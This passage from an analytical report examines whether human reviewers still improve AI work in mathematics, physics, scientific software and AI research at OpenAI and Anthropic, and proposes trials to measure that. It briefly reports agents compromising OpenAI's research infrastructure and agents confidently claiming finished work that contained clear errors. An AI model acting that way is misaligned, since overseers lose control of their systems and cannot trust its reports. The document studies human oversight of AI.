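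A dispute over credit complicates the comparison further. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had used a specific method on a related one, and that OpenAI denies the allegations. OpenAI says a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, but neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force.

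According to Willison's post on the announcement, also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the pair had worked on the problem for almost a year, using both Codex and Claude, before a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster, whom Willison quotes, says that the pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex. When he asked OpenAI about this, it told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about whether the model had been trained on their sessions. Even if the agents learned nothing from the pair, the rumour helped the people directing the agents by suggesting that such problems could now be solved.

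Other results suggest that finding an answer often doesn't require mathematical expertise. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical training have sometimes prompted the agents that solved open problems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000. People then worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

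### Forty-nine right answers out of fifty

TheoPhysEval shows more clearly how much a human partner could still add. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. None was a famous open question, since the contributors mostly extended known methods to new cases. They tried to make the problems hard but, unlike the designers of CentaurEval, didn't discard the ones AI could solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so another run might give a slightly different score.

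No human-AI teams were tested, but a team could have gained at most one right answer in 50, because Astra failed only one problem. That problem asked for an equation that would generate a given curve. The person who set it had started from the equation, an advantage that a researcher given only the curve wouldn't have.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as errors. When they consulted the expert contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. If the experts had replaced Astra's answers with their own, each of these would have been a false override. By the break-even rule, a reviewer who corrects half the errors of a 98% accurate AI must spoil fewer than about 1% of its right answers, so even one false override in 49, or about 2%, is too many. The physicists avoided false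 overrides by checking both answers whenever they differed.

Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback from a researcher would substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested. This is plausible, because some of those agents' mistakes would be obvious to an expert. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which got 27 problems right, cost only about $1.60 less per problem than Astra. A physicist who spent even five minutes correcting DeepSeek would probably have done better to pay for Astra, the stronger model.

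Other tests show why a high score on final answers may not be enough. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest got more than 95% right, but models sometimes reached a correct answer through reasoning that didn't support it. This does little harm when the correct answer is already known, but in new research it isn't, so someone has to judge the argument itself.

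*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the theoretical conditions in published work and asked models to derive the consequences. Without outside sources, five models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. Tools helped four of the models complete more of them, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The problems and models differed from TheoPhysEval's, so these scores don't contradict Astra's result, but they suggest that near-perfect accuracy on one set of calculations may not carry over to every derivation.

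### What a proof checker takes over

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from what has already been proved. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how confident the author was. In terms of the review formula, the kernel catches every invalid proof and rejects no valid one, apart from the remote chance of a bug, so a human reader can't improve on its check.

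The human role in checking proofs shrank quickly during 2026. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In September, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the theorem people wanted to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes that for every such number, there are two primes that add up to *at least* that number. Lean would accept a very short, valid proof of this statement because there are arbitrarily large primes, but that proof would be useless for proving the intended theorem.

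A similar mistake would make the Navier–Stokes problem easy. If the formal statement required the force to be smooth only before the moment of blowup, the force could become infinite at that moment. Anyone could then choose a flow that blows up, substitute it into the equations, and call whatever was left over the force. Lean would accept this too, so somebody has to compare the formal definitions with the official problem.

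Lean users raised this worry in January 2026 while discussing a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Tomas Skrivan recalled that the collection containing the formal statement was mostly AI-generated and had many issues. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point about OpenAI's ten August results. Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

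Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. This check may not always need a person. The Millennium problem has an official description, so several AI systems could independently translate it into Lean and compare their versions. A person is harder to replace when the theorem is about something new, because only the people who wanted it know what they meant.

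With a proof checker, people can also put off understanding a proof. On 20 November, Tao reported that Alpöge had used an internal AI model to generate an enormous proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof existed only in Lean, and other mathematicians then began trying to work out its strategy.

### Explaining the answer

Tao ranked the November results by how far people had "digested" them. The Euler proof came first because its authors had written a readable version. The Navier–Stokes proof was technically readable and its general strategy was clear, but it still needed a professionally written version. The Riemann proof came last. All three had formal versions in Lean, so the ranking reflects how well people understood the proofs, not how certain they were to be correct.

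People clearly worked on the explanations. Tao (2026) wrote in September that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking arguments with significant AI input into an acceptable form, and that events had forced them to publish early. Buckmaster explained some of the main ideas to him by telephone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". That is one expert's preference, but Tao is the kind of reader the proof was meant for. AI also helped write the readable Euler paper, so a human-AI team produced the best explanation among the November results.

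Work on explaining a proof can continue long after a computer has checked it. In November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) returned to the version of the problem that OpenAI had solved in September. A simpler proof can help other mathematicians adapt the method, as Buckmaster and his colleagues adapted Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

AI systems may not need explanations written for people. OpenAI gave its agents' Euler solution directly to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, which then solved the problem. A person who makes a proof easier to read may therefore add little if the only goal is to prove more theorems. But if the goal is for mathematicians to understand fluids better, the result needs to include an explanation they can follow as well as a formal proof.

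### Scientific software without a quick check

Most scientific work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected accounts of eight projects in which scientists used coding agents to repair, speed up or replace research software, mostly in biology. OpenAI, which employs Li, published the report in July 2026. The people who did each project described it themselves, and nobody independently reproduced all the results.

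In seven of the eight projects, people put most of their effort into deciding how to test the software and whether the evidence was good enough. The agents could often produce a first version quickly, but rare cases and small numerical differences took much longer to resolve. Small artificial datasets made changes quick to test, but real data repeatedly revealed problems the artificial data had missed.

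The agents' claims to have finished were unreliable. According to OpenAI's summary of the report (2026), the agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. The most successful projects compared the output with something outside the agent's control, such as an older program's results or simulated data with known answers.

Even when two programs agree closely in a test, someone may still have to decide whether the remaining differences matter. One group used agents to replace STAR, a program that works out where fragments of RNA came from in a genome. On 10,000 fragments from yeast, the new program agreed with STAR 99.815% of the time in one of two tests. At that rate, 100 million fragments would produce about 185,000 disagreements. These might not affect a study if they were scattered at random, but they could change its conclusion if they were concentrated in one gene.

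Another project, HelixForge, inserts known mutations into real genetic data so that scientists can test how well other programs detect them. The standard tool left a detectable trace in the data it edited, and an exact copy would have done the same. Instead of trying to match the old output, the developers compared the mutation frequencies with the intended ones, and found that the average error had fallen from 0.076 to 0.034. The agents could work towards this target only after someone had realised that the old output was the wrong target.

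Validation can easily become the bottleneck. If validation used to take 40 of a project's 100 hours, then by Amdahl's law, faster programming alone can make the project at most two and a half times faster. The project would then benefit much more from agents that could do some of the validation, if people could tell whether those agents were right.

The eighth project, HI.SIM, ran with essentially no human intervention after the first prompt. It shows that an agent can sometimes complete scientific software without continuing supervision, but not how often. None of the other seven projects had a comparable run without people. Judging by their accounts, human validation probably caught errors the agents had missed, though another agent with access to the same real data and reference results might have caught some of them.

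## How much AI research inside the labs still needs people

AI companies also use agents to write and test research software, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of this work their own agents do. Some of the figures measure activity, such as how long agents run or how much code they write. Others measure unaided success, meaning how often an agent completes a task without human intervention, or uplift, meaning how much AI speeds people up. The crossover depends on how much value a person adds to what the AI would have produced alone, which hardly any of the published figures measure directly.

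### More agents, more code, more experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By November the median had reached $2,400, according to a second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

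Running time is a poor guide to results. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed test adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures delegation, so nobody can read from it how many people the agents could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had grown a lot since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code also measures activity, and Anthropic thinks it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

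One of OpenAI's activity figures suggests that agents have taken over some of the technical help researchers used to give each other. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Some teams have also held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run, and one stopped because so few people came. That team now spends the time improving its systems instead.

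### How often the agents succeed alone

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

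All of these figures measure unaided success, and they depend on how OpenAI counts. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. If the November count did the same, and a fifth of the tasks had uncertain outcomes, a reported 46% could correspond to anything from 37% to 57% of all tasks.

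Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. OpenAI found that they were handing over higher-level and longer work than before. Even among tasks of the same length, this can hide progress, as these invented figures show:

| | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Share of harder tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80% | 20% | 60% | 44% |
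| Autumn | 90% | 30% | 80% | 42% |

The agents got better at both kinds of task, but the overall rate fell. The real rate doubled, so if researchers were delegating harder work by October, the agents may have improved by more than the doubling suggests. Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped delegating the rest, which would raise the rate without the agents improving. The figures also exclude work that nobody delegates.

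### Who deserves credit for the other 54%?

Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and agents complete 46 of them without help. Researchers step in on another 40, and 30 of those succeed. The remaining 14 fail without anyone stepping in. The team has completed 76 tasks, but we can't tell how many of them needed human help unless we know how many of the 40 the agents would have completed alone.

| Agents would have finished, of the 40 | AI alone | Team | Added by people |
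|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 76 | +30 |
| 25 | 71 | 76 | +5 |
| 36 | 82 | 76 | −6 |

Without help, the agents succeed 46% of the time in every row. In the first row, researchers stepped in only when an agent was hopelessly stuck. In the last row, they mostly interrupted runs that were going well and ruined a few of them, much as the radiologists in the knee study rejected correct answers.

According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. I expect the truth to be nearer the first row than the last, because researchers have little reason to interrupt an agent that is doing well. Some interventions supply judgement that the agent may lack, such as abandoning a bad approach, but others supply facts that could have been in the instructions, such as the new location of a dataset.

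The agent can also try again instead of getting human help. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, at least one would succeed 71% of the time with two attempts and 84% of the time with three. The real gain would be smaller because repeated attempts at one task often fail for the same reason. Someone or something also has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

People don't necessarily add the most value where agents fail most often. If agents fail at 21 of 100 monitoring tasks, people rescue 10 of those, and each rescue saves $50,000 of wasted training, their help is worth $500,000. If agents fail at 75 of 100 coding tasks, people rescue 40, and each rescue saves $2,000 of delay, their help is worth $80,000. The failure rates match OpenAI's, but the other numbers are invented, and different ones could make their help worth more on the coding tasks.

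### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI R&D falls at each level of an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. Level 0 is work without AI, and levels 1 and 2 cover AI assistance. At level 3 people and AI collaborate, at level 4 the AI leads, and at level 5 it works with full autonomy.

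Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

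*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) gives Anthropic's example of level 4. A data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and asks it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. People supervise, check the work and make the final decision.

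The engineer in this example might approve every repair without changing anything, or might stop the one repair in fifty that would have corrupted months of data. Either way, Claude led the work. The index describes who does what, so it can't show whether the person improved the result. The absence of level 5 also doesn't show that people are still necessary, because Anthropic may keep someone in charge of a task that Claude could do equally well alone, either out of caution or because nobody has tried removing them.

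Using Claude as the grader could bias the results, and the records may leave out some of the human work. If two researchers settle the approach over lunch and one of them then gives Claude a short instruction, the records may make Claude's share look larger than it was. Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparing laboratories would require a common method and outside verification. It plans to have independent evaluators check such figures.

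The share of work that Claude leads depends heavily on where that line is drawn, because roughly two thirds of the work sits just below it, at level 3. If a more generous grader moved a fifth of that work up a level, the share would rise from 26% to about 39%. The jump from under 1% may also mean that many tasks were already close to the line in February. The jump is strong evidence that Claude took on more of the work, but weaker evidence of how much more.

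OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't conflict. OpenAI counts successes among delegated tasks of a certain length, and a single human intervention excludes a task. Anthropic's figure covers all its measured AI R&D, and people can check the work at level 4.

### What staff say about their own speed

The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask people how much faster AI makes them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. In a review that May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options, and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

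Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. In a survey of 20 people, for example, that would shift the result by five percentage points. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the Risk Report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including the survey. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

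METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking, in its argument, the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher would not measure this speedup, because a model can make everyone much faster without replacing anyone.

A claim that AI makes staff "four times" as productive needs a definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, defines a fourfold uplift as one where Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. Those hours include meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post described a fourfold uplift by this standard as very unlikely at the time.

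### Is Anthropic's research twice as fast?

METR then tried to measure the speed of progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

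The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because the earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on about twice the historical rate, but said it would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not carry over to more complex work.

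This measures uplift for the whole laboratory, comparing its combined people, agents and compute with its own past. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, AI's help alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who trusts METR therefore has good reason to believe that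 progress sped up, but less reason to accept a particular figure for AI's share.

The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

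The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has since crossed it.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

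Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from using more compute for training and partly from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Let s be the share of past progress that came from algorithms. To double the total, algorithmic progress must become

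1 + 1/s

times as fast, which is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as fast for progress to be two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the 4 to 9 figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

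In July, Kwa (2026) cited a rule of thumb that progress scales with researchers' speed to the power 0.55. Under that rule, an uplift of only 3.5 would double progress. The calculations differ because they make different assumptions about compute and the supply of ideas, not because they use different measurements. METR found reports like the staff's unreliable, so agreement with the staff's figure is also weaker support than it looks.

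Even if the estimate of 10 were correct, it would not show whether teams still outperform AI alone, because, like the trials of developers, it doesn't compare the two. If AI alone would produce nine times as much as an unaided researcher, the person adds a tenth of the team's output, but if it would produce 11 times as much, the person lowers the output.

### Which phases still depend on people

OpenAI sorts its agents' work into the six phases of a classification by Epoch AI. Combined with the other evidence, this gives a rough map of where people remain:

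| Phase | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | Very little of their output is high-level planning | Set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system |
| Design ideas and specifications | Carry out well-defined projects | Turn vague aims into questions an agent can pursue |
| Build code and datasets | Write most of the code, but often fail at code for serving models | Steer the longer tasks and check difficult changes |
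| Run training and experiments | Monitor runs and fix many technical problems | Deal with failures that agents miss or can't repair |
| Analyse results | Reproduce published findings from the original code and data | Judge which results are worth following up |
| Communicate | Draft reports and explanations | Decide what others need to know and act on it |

The evidence is strongest for building and running, where researchers have delegated enough work for OpenAI to count successes. It is weakest for communication, and that row is partly a judgement based on how people use agents in other fields.

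The small share of planning in the agents' output is weak evidence about who makes the decisions. An agent might need 200 tokens to choose an experiment and 200,000 to program it, so planning would be about 0.1% of its output even if it made every decision. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence, but it describes how the company works and doesn't show that agents would choose worse.

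Anthropic has tested something closer to that by comparing the next step Claude proposed in research work with the step the human took. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the April score means that Claude's step was better 64% of the time, researchers who always kept their own choice would do worse than Claude. They could still do better than Claude if they recognised the cases in which their own step was better, which is the same problem the managers faced in the chess simulation. Choosing a single step is also a much smaller decision than choosing whether to start the project.

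Agents have done worse when they had to sustain this kind of judgement over a whole project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes a test built on two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors wrote down their main research questions, and leading agents received those questions along with thousands of dollars of credit. The agents fell short, even though people had already chosen the questions. Two papers are a small sample and models have improved since, but most tests of research agents use tasks whose success is easy to verify, so they would miss this weakness.

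The bottleneck arithmetic implies that people's remaining tasks should take up more of their time as agents speed up the rest, as OpenAI expects. Progress has still been accelerating so far. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. People may still be essential to choosing research directions, but they seem able to choose fast enough for now.

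People at the labs sometimes deliberately slow the work down. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% the following week, and researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models. A task-success rate doesn't measure the value of these decisions, and an agent that ignored the danger and finished its task would have scored higher.

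## Tests that would show the human no longer helps

AI laboratories could measure what their researchers add to agents' work, because they control which tasks the agents get and when people may step in. The easiest test to run needs only good records of work that people already review.

### Scoring both sides of an override

Each time a reviewer is about to change or reject an AI's answer, the company saves the original. Later, someone who doesn't know which version came from the AI scores both the original and the final answer. This compares the team with the AI alone on the same tasks.

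Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers and overrides 70 of them. In this invented log, independent scoring gives:

| | Approved | Overridden, final answer right | Overridden, final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 910 | 0 | 40 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

The reviewer corrected 20 wrong answers and made 40 right answers wrong. The other 10 overrides each replaced one wrong answer with another. The overrides caused a net loss of 20 right answers, which lowered accuracy from 95% to 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

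The company can calculate the reviewer's net effect by scoring only the 70 overrides, because the team and the AI gave the same answer in the other 930 cases. Scoring the approved answers too, or a random sample of them, would show that the reviewer corrected 40% of the AI's errors and made 4.2% of its right answers wrong. By the break-even formula, this reviewer would help only if the AI were less than about 90% accurate.

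The scoring has to be independent. Reviewers who marked their own overrides might well report that they had caught 70 errors.

In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, then made a final decision. A log of all three steps is enough to measure how well the clinician, the AI and the two together perform, although committing to a diagnosis first may make people reluctant to change it. The spinal X-ray study shows why the log should include cases where the clinician and the AI agreed. Where they disagreed, the final decisions were right in 36 more cases than the AI's. But in 26 of the 288 cases, the clinician and the AI had agreed and the final decision contradicted both, which lost a net six right answers and reduced the gain over the AI to 30.

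An override log works only if the AI finishes its answer before the person acts. If a researcher redirects an agent on the second day of a five-day task, there is no AI-alone result to score.

### Randomly assigning whole tasks

For longer work, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes trials that compare people alone, AI alone and teams on AI research tasks, with the team's way of working fixed in advance. If the team does best and its human members mostly reviewed the AI's work, the result also suggests that review improves the output. That result would be only weak evidence about review if the people and the AI worked on separate parts of the task.

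A trial of this kind tests particular people using a particular method. An AI that beats a team of novices may still lose to a team of experts, and experts may lose to it only because they were assigned a poor method.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose the AI alone is right 95% of the time and the team 93%, as in the log. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, meaning that a trial would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The number of tasks needed in each arm is about

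n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Here that is

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200.

METR's follow-up trial of developers included more than 800 tasks. A trial of that size, with 400 tasks in each arm, would detect this two-point loss only about 22% of the time, so review could easily do harm unnoticed. Such harm becomes harder to detect as AI improves, and telling 99.5% from 99.3% takes about 23,000 tasks per arm.

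The override log requires far fewer answers because it compares two versions of the same answers, most of which are identical. With overrides like those in the example, about 1,200 reviewed answers would give the same 80% chance of detecting the loss.

To establish a crossover, researchers need to show that any advantage the team has over the AI alone is too small to matter. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. For example, if a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, review must raise accuracy by two percentage points to pay for itself. To show that review falls short of this, the whole confidence interval for the team's advantage must lie below two points. If the team and the AI are both 95% accurate, a trial with about 1,900 tasks per arm has an 80% chance of showing this.

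### Randomly withholding help during a run

Researchers can also randomise review at each step of an agent's work, as Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did in *Knowing When to Intervene*. In one of their tests, an agent handled requests from simulated shop customers. Each time the agent proposed using a tool, such as one to cancel an order, a reviewer had a 50% chance of seeing the proposal first. The reviewer, the AI model GPT-6 Luna, could approve the step, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

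This design can show which steps benefit from review. When the agent ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing steps that only looked up information made almost no difference on average, but reviewing lookups of account details improved the agent's success rate.

These results measure the value of one review when each later step still has a 50% chance of being reviewed. If a later review would have caught the same mistake, the earlier one looks unimportant, even though removing all review might do a lot of damage. A test for a crossover should therefore compare reviewed runs with runs that nobody reviews. Sawarni and colleagues estimated this difference for nine selective review rules with a statistical model based on 2,280 runs, then checked each rule with 456 new runs. For an agent using the small GPT-5 nano model, both methods gave positive estimates for all nine rules.

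Testing many kinds of step also produces false positives. A second test had 49 overlapping groups of steps, so about one would seem to benefit by chance even if review did nothing. The agents were small models, and the paper leaves open whether the effects shrink as agents improve.

A laboratory could run a similar experiment with people. When a researcher tried to step in, software would block the intervention in, say, one case in ten and let the agent continue. This would show how often agents would have finished without help, which OpenAI's figures don't measure. A good estimate would require hundreds of blocked cases.

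A test that blocks interventions would cover only the safer cases, because no sensible laboratory would block one that might prevent a disaster. Simulations avoid this problem, but they contain only the disasters their designers thought of. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches an agent do simulated office work and may replace one irreversible action per run. The supervisor loses credit both for letting a mistake through and for breaking a run that would have succeeded.

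### Giving the AI the person's budget

As in chess, comparing a human-AI team with AI alone on equal compute leaves out the cost of the human. To account for it, the AI-alone arm needs extra compute that costs as much as the human does.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. If that researcher costs the company $1,600 a day, the AI working alone should get $4,000 a day to match the team's total cost. If the AI loses to the team when given $2,400 but wins when given $4,000, the person still improves the output, but the company would do better to spend the person's $1,600 on more compute. The work has then passed the cost end point but not the output end point.

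This test can be unfair to the AI if it has no good way to use the money, for example because it can't reliably choose the best of several attempts. If compute is scarce, the test can also be unfair to the person when the list price of compute understates what the laboratory gives up by using it.

Asking staff is a poor substitute for running the test. In a survey of 101 people reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests respondents value agents highly, but they would keep 60% of their colleagues, so the answer doesn't show what the agents could do without any.

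### How a trial can give the wrong answer

A trial that tests only whether human-AI teams still outperform AI alone can leave out the arm in which people work without AI. That arm is hard to run because people may refuse to take part, as METR found when it recruited developers, or may not finish their tasks. METR (2026) reports that one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon the hardest tasks, the results will overstate how well they work without AI. METR has considered addressing these problems with shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks.

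The choice of tasks can also bias the result. Researchers delegate different work as agents improve, so a trial that uses only delegated tasks will test something different each year. A trial should draw tasks at random from all work of the relevant kind, including jobs that nobody would currently give to an agent. Repeating some tasks with later models would then help show whether results changed because the agents improved or because the tasks were easier.

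Trials often give the AI working alone a poor setup. Suppose the engineer on the human-AI team knows about a server shutdown that the AI's two-line task description leaves out. If the team wins, that may only show that the description was too short. A fair trial would give the AI everything the engineer could reasonably have written down beforehand, along with the same tools and permission to retry.

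A test can also become so easy that the AI alone scores almost 100% and a team can't do noticeably better. That is a real crossover for those tasks, but people may still add a great deal to harder ones. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

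Finally, the result can depend on how quality is measured. In a study by METR (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of software tasks. When METR examined some of its changes by hand, none was ready to merge.

Tests can make people look dispensable too early, while human judges may make them look necessary for too long, especially if the judges' own jobs are at stake. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the research group's own work, including graphic design and research planning, by the standards it expects of its staff. The best models scored 65% on average. Those standards may be right, but they come from an organisation assessing whether AI can do its own jobs. Outside judges who don't know who did the work would be more convincing, though they may easily recognise AI-written work. The faults that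 users later report are another measure, and one that depends less on opinion.

### Why people intervene less often

Companies can count interventions without running a trial, and OpenAI tracks how often people step in on its agents' tasks. But interventions can become rarer either because agents need less help or because people pay less attention. These invented figures are for 1,000 tasks, with one error at most in each:

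| | Errors the agent made | Errors people caught | Errors people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| This year, if the agent improved | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| This year, if people paid less attention | 100 | 30 | 70 |

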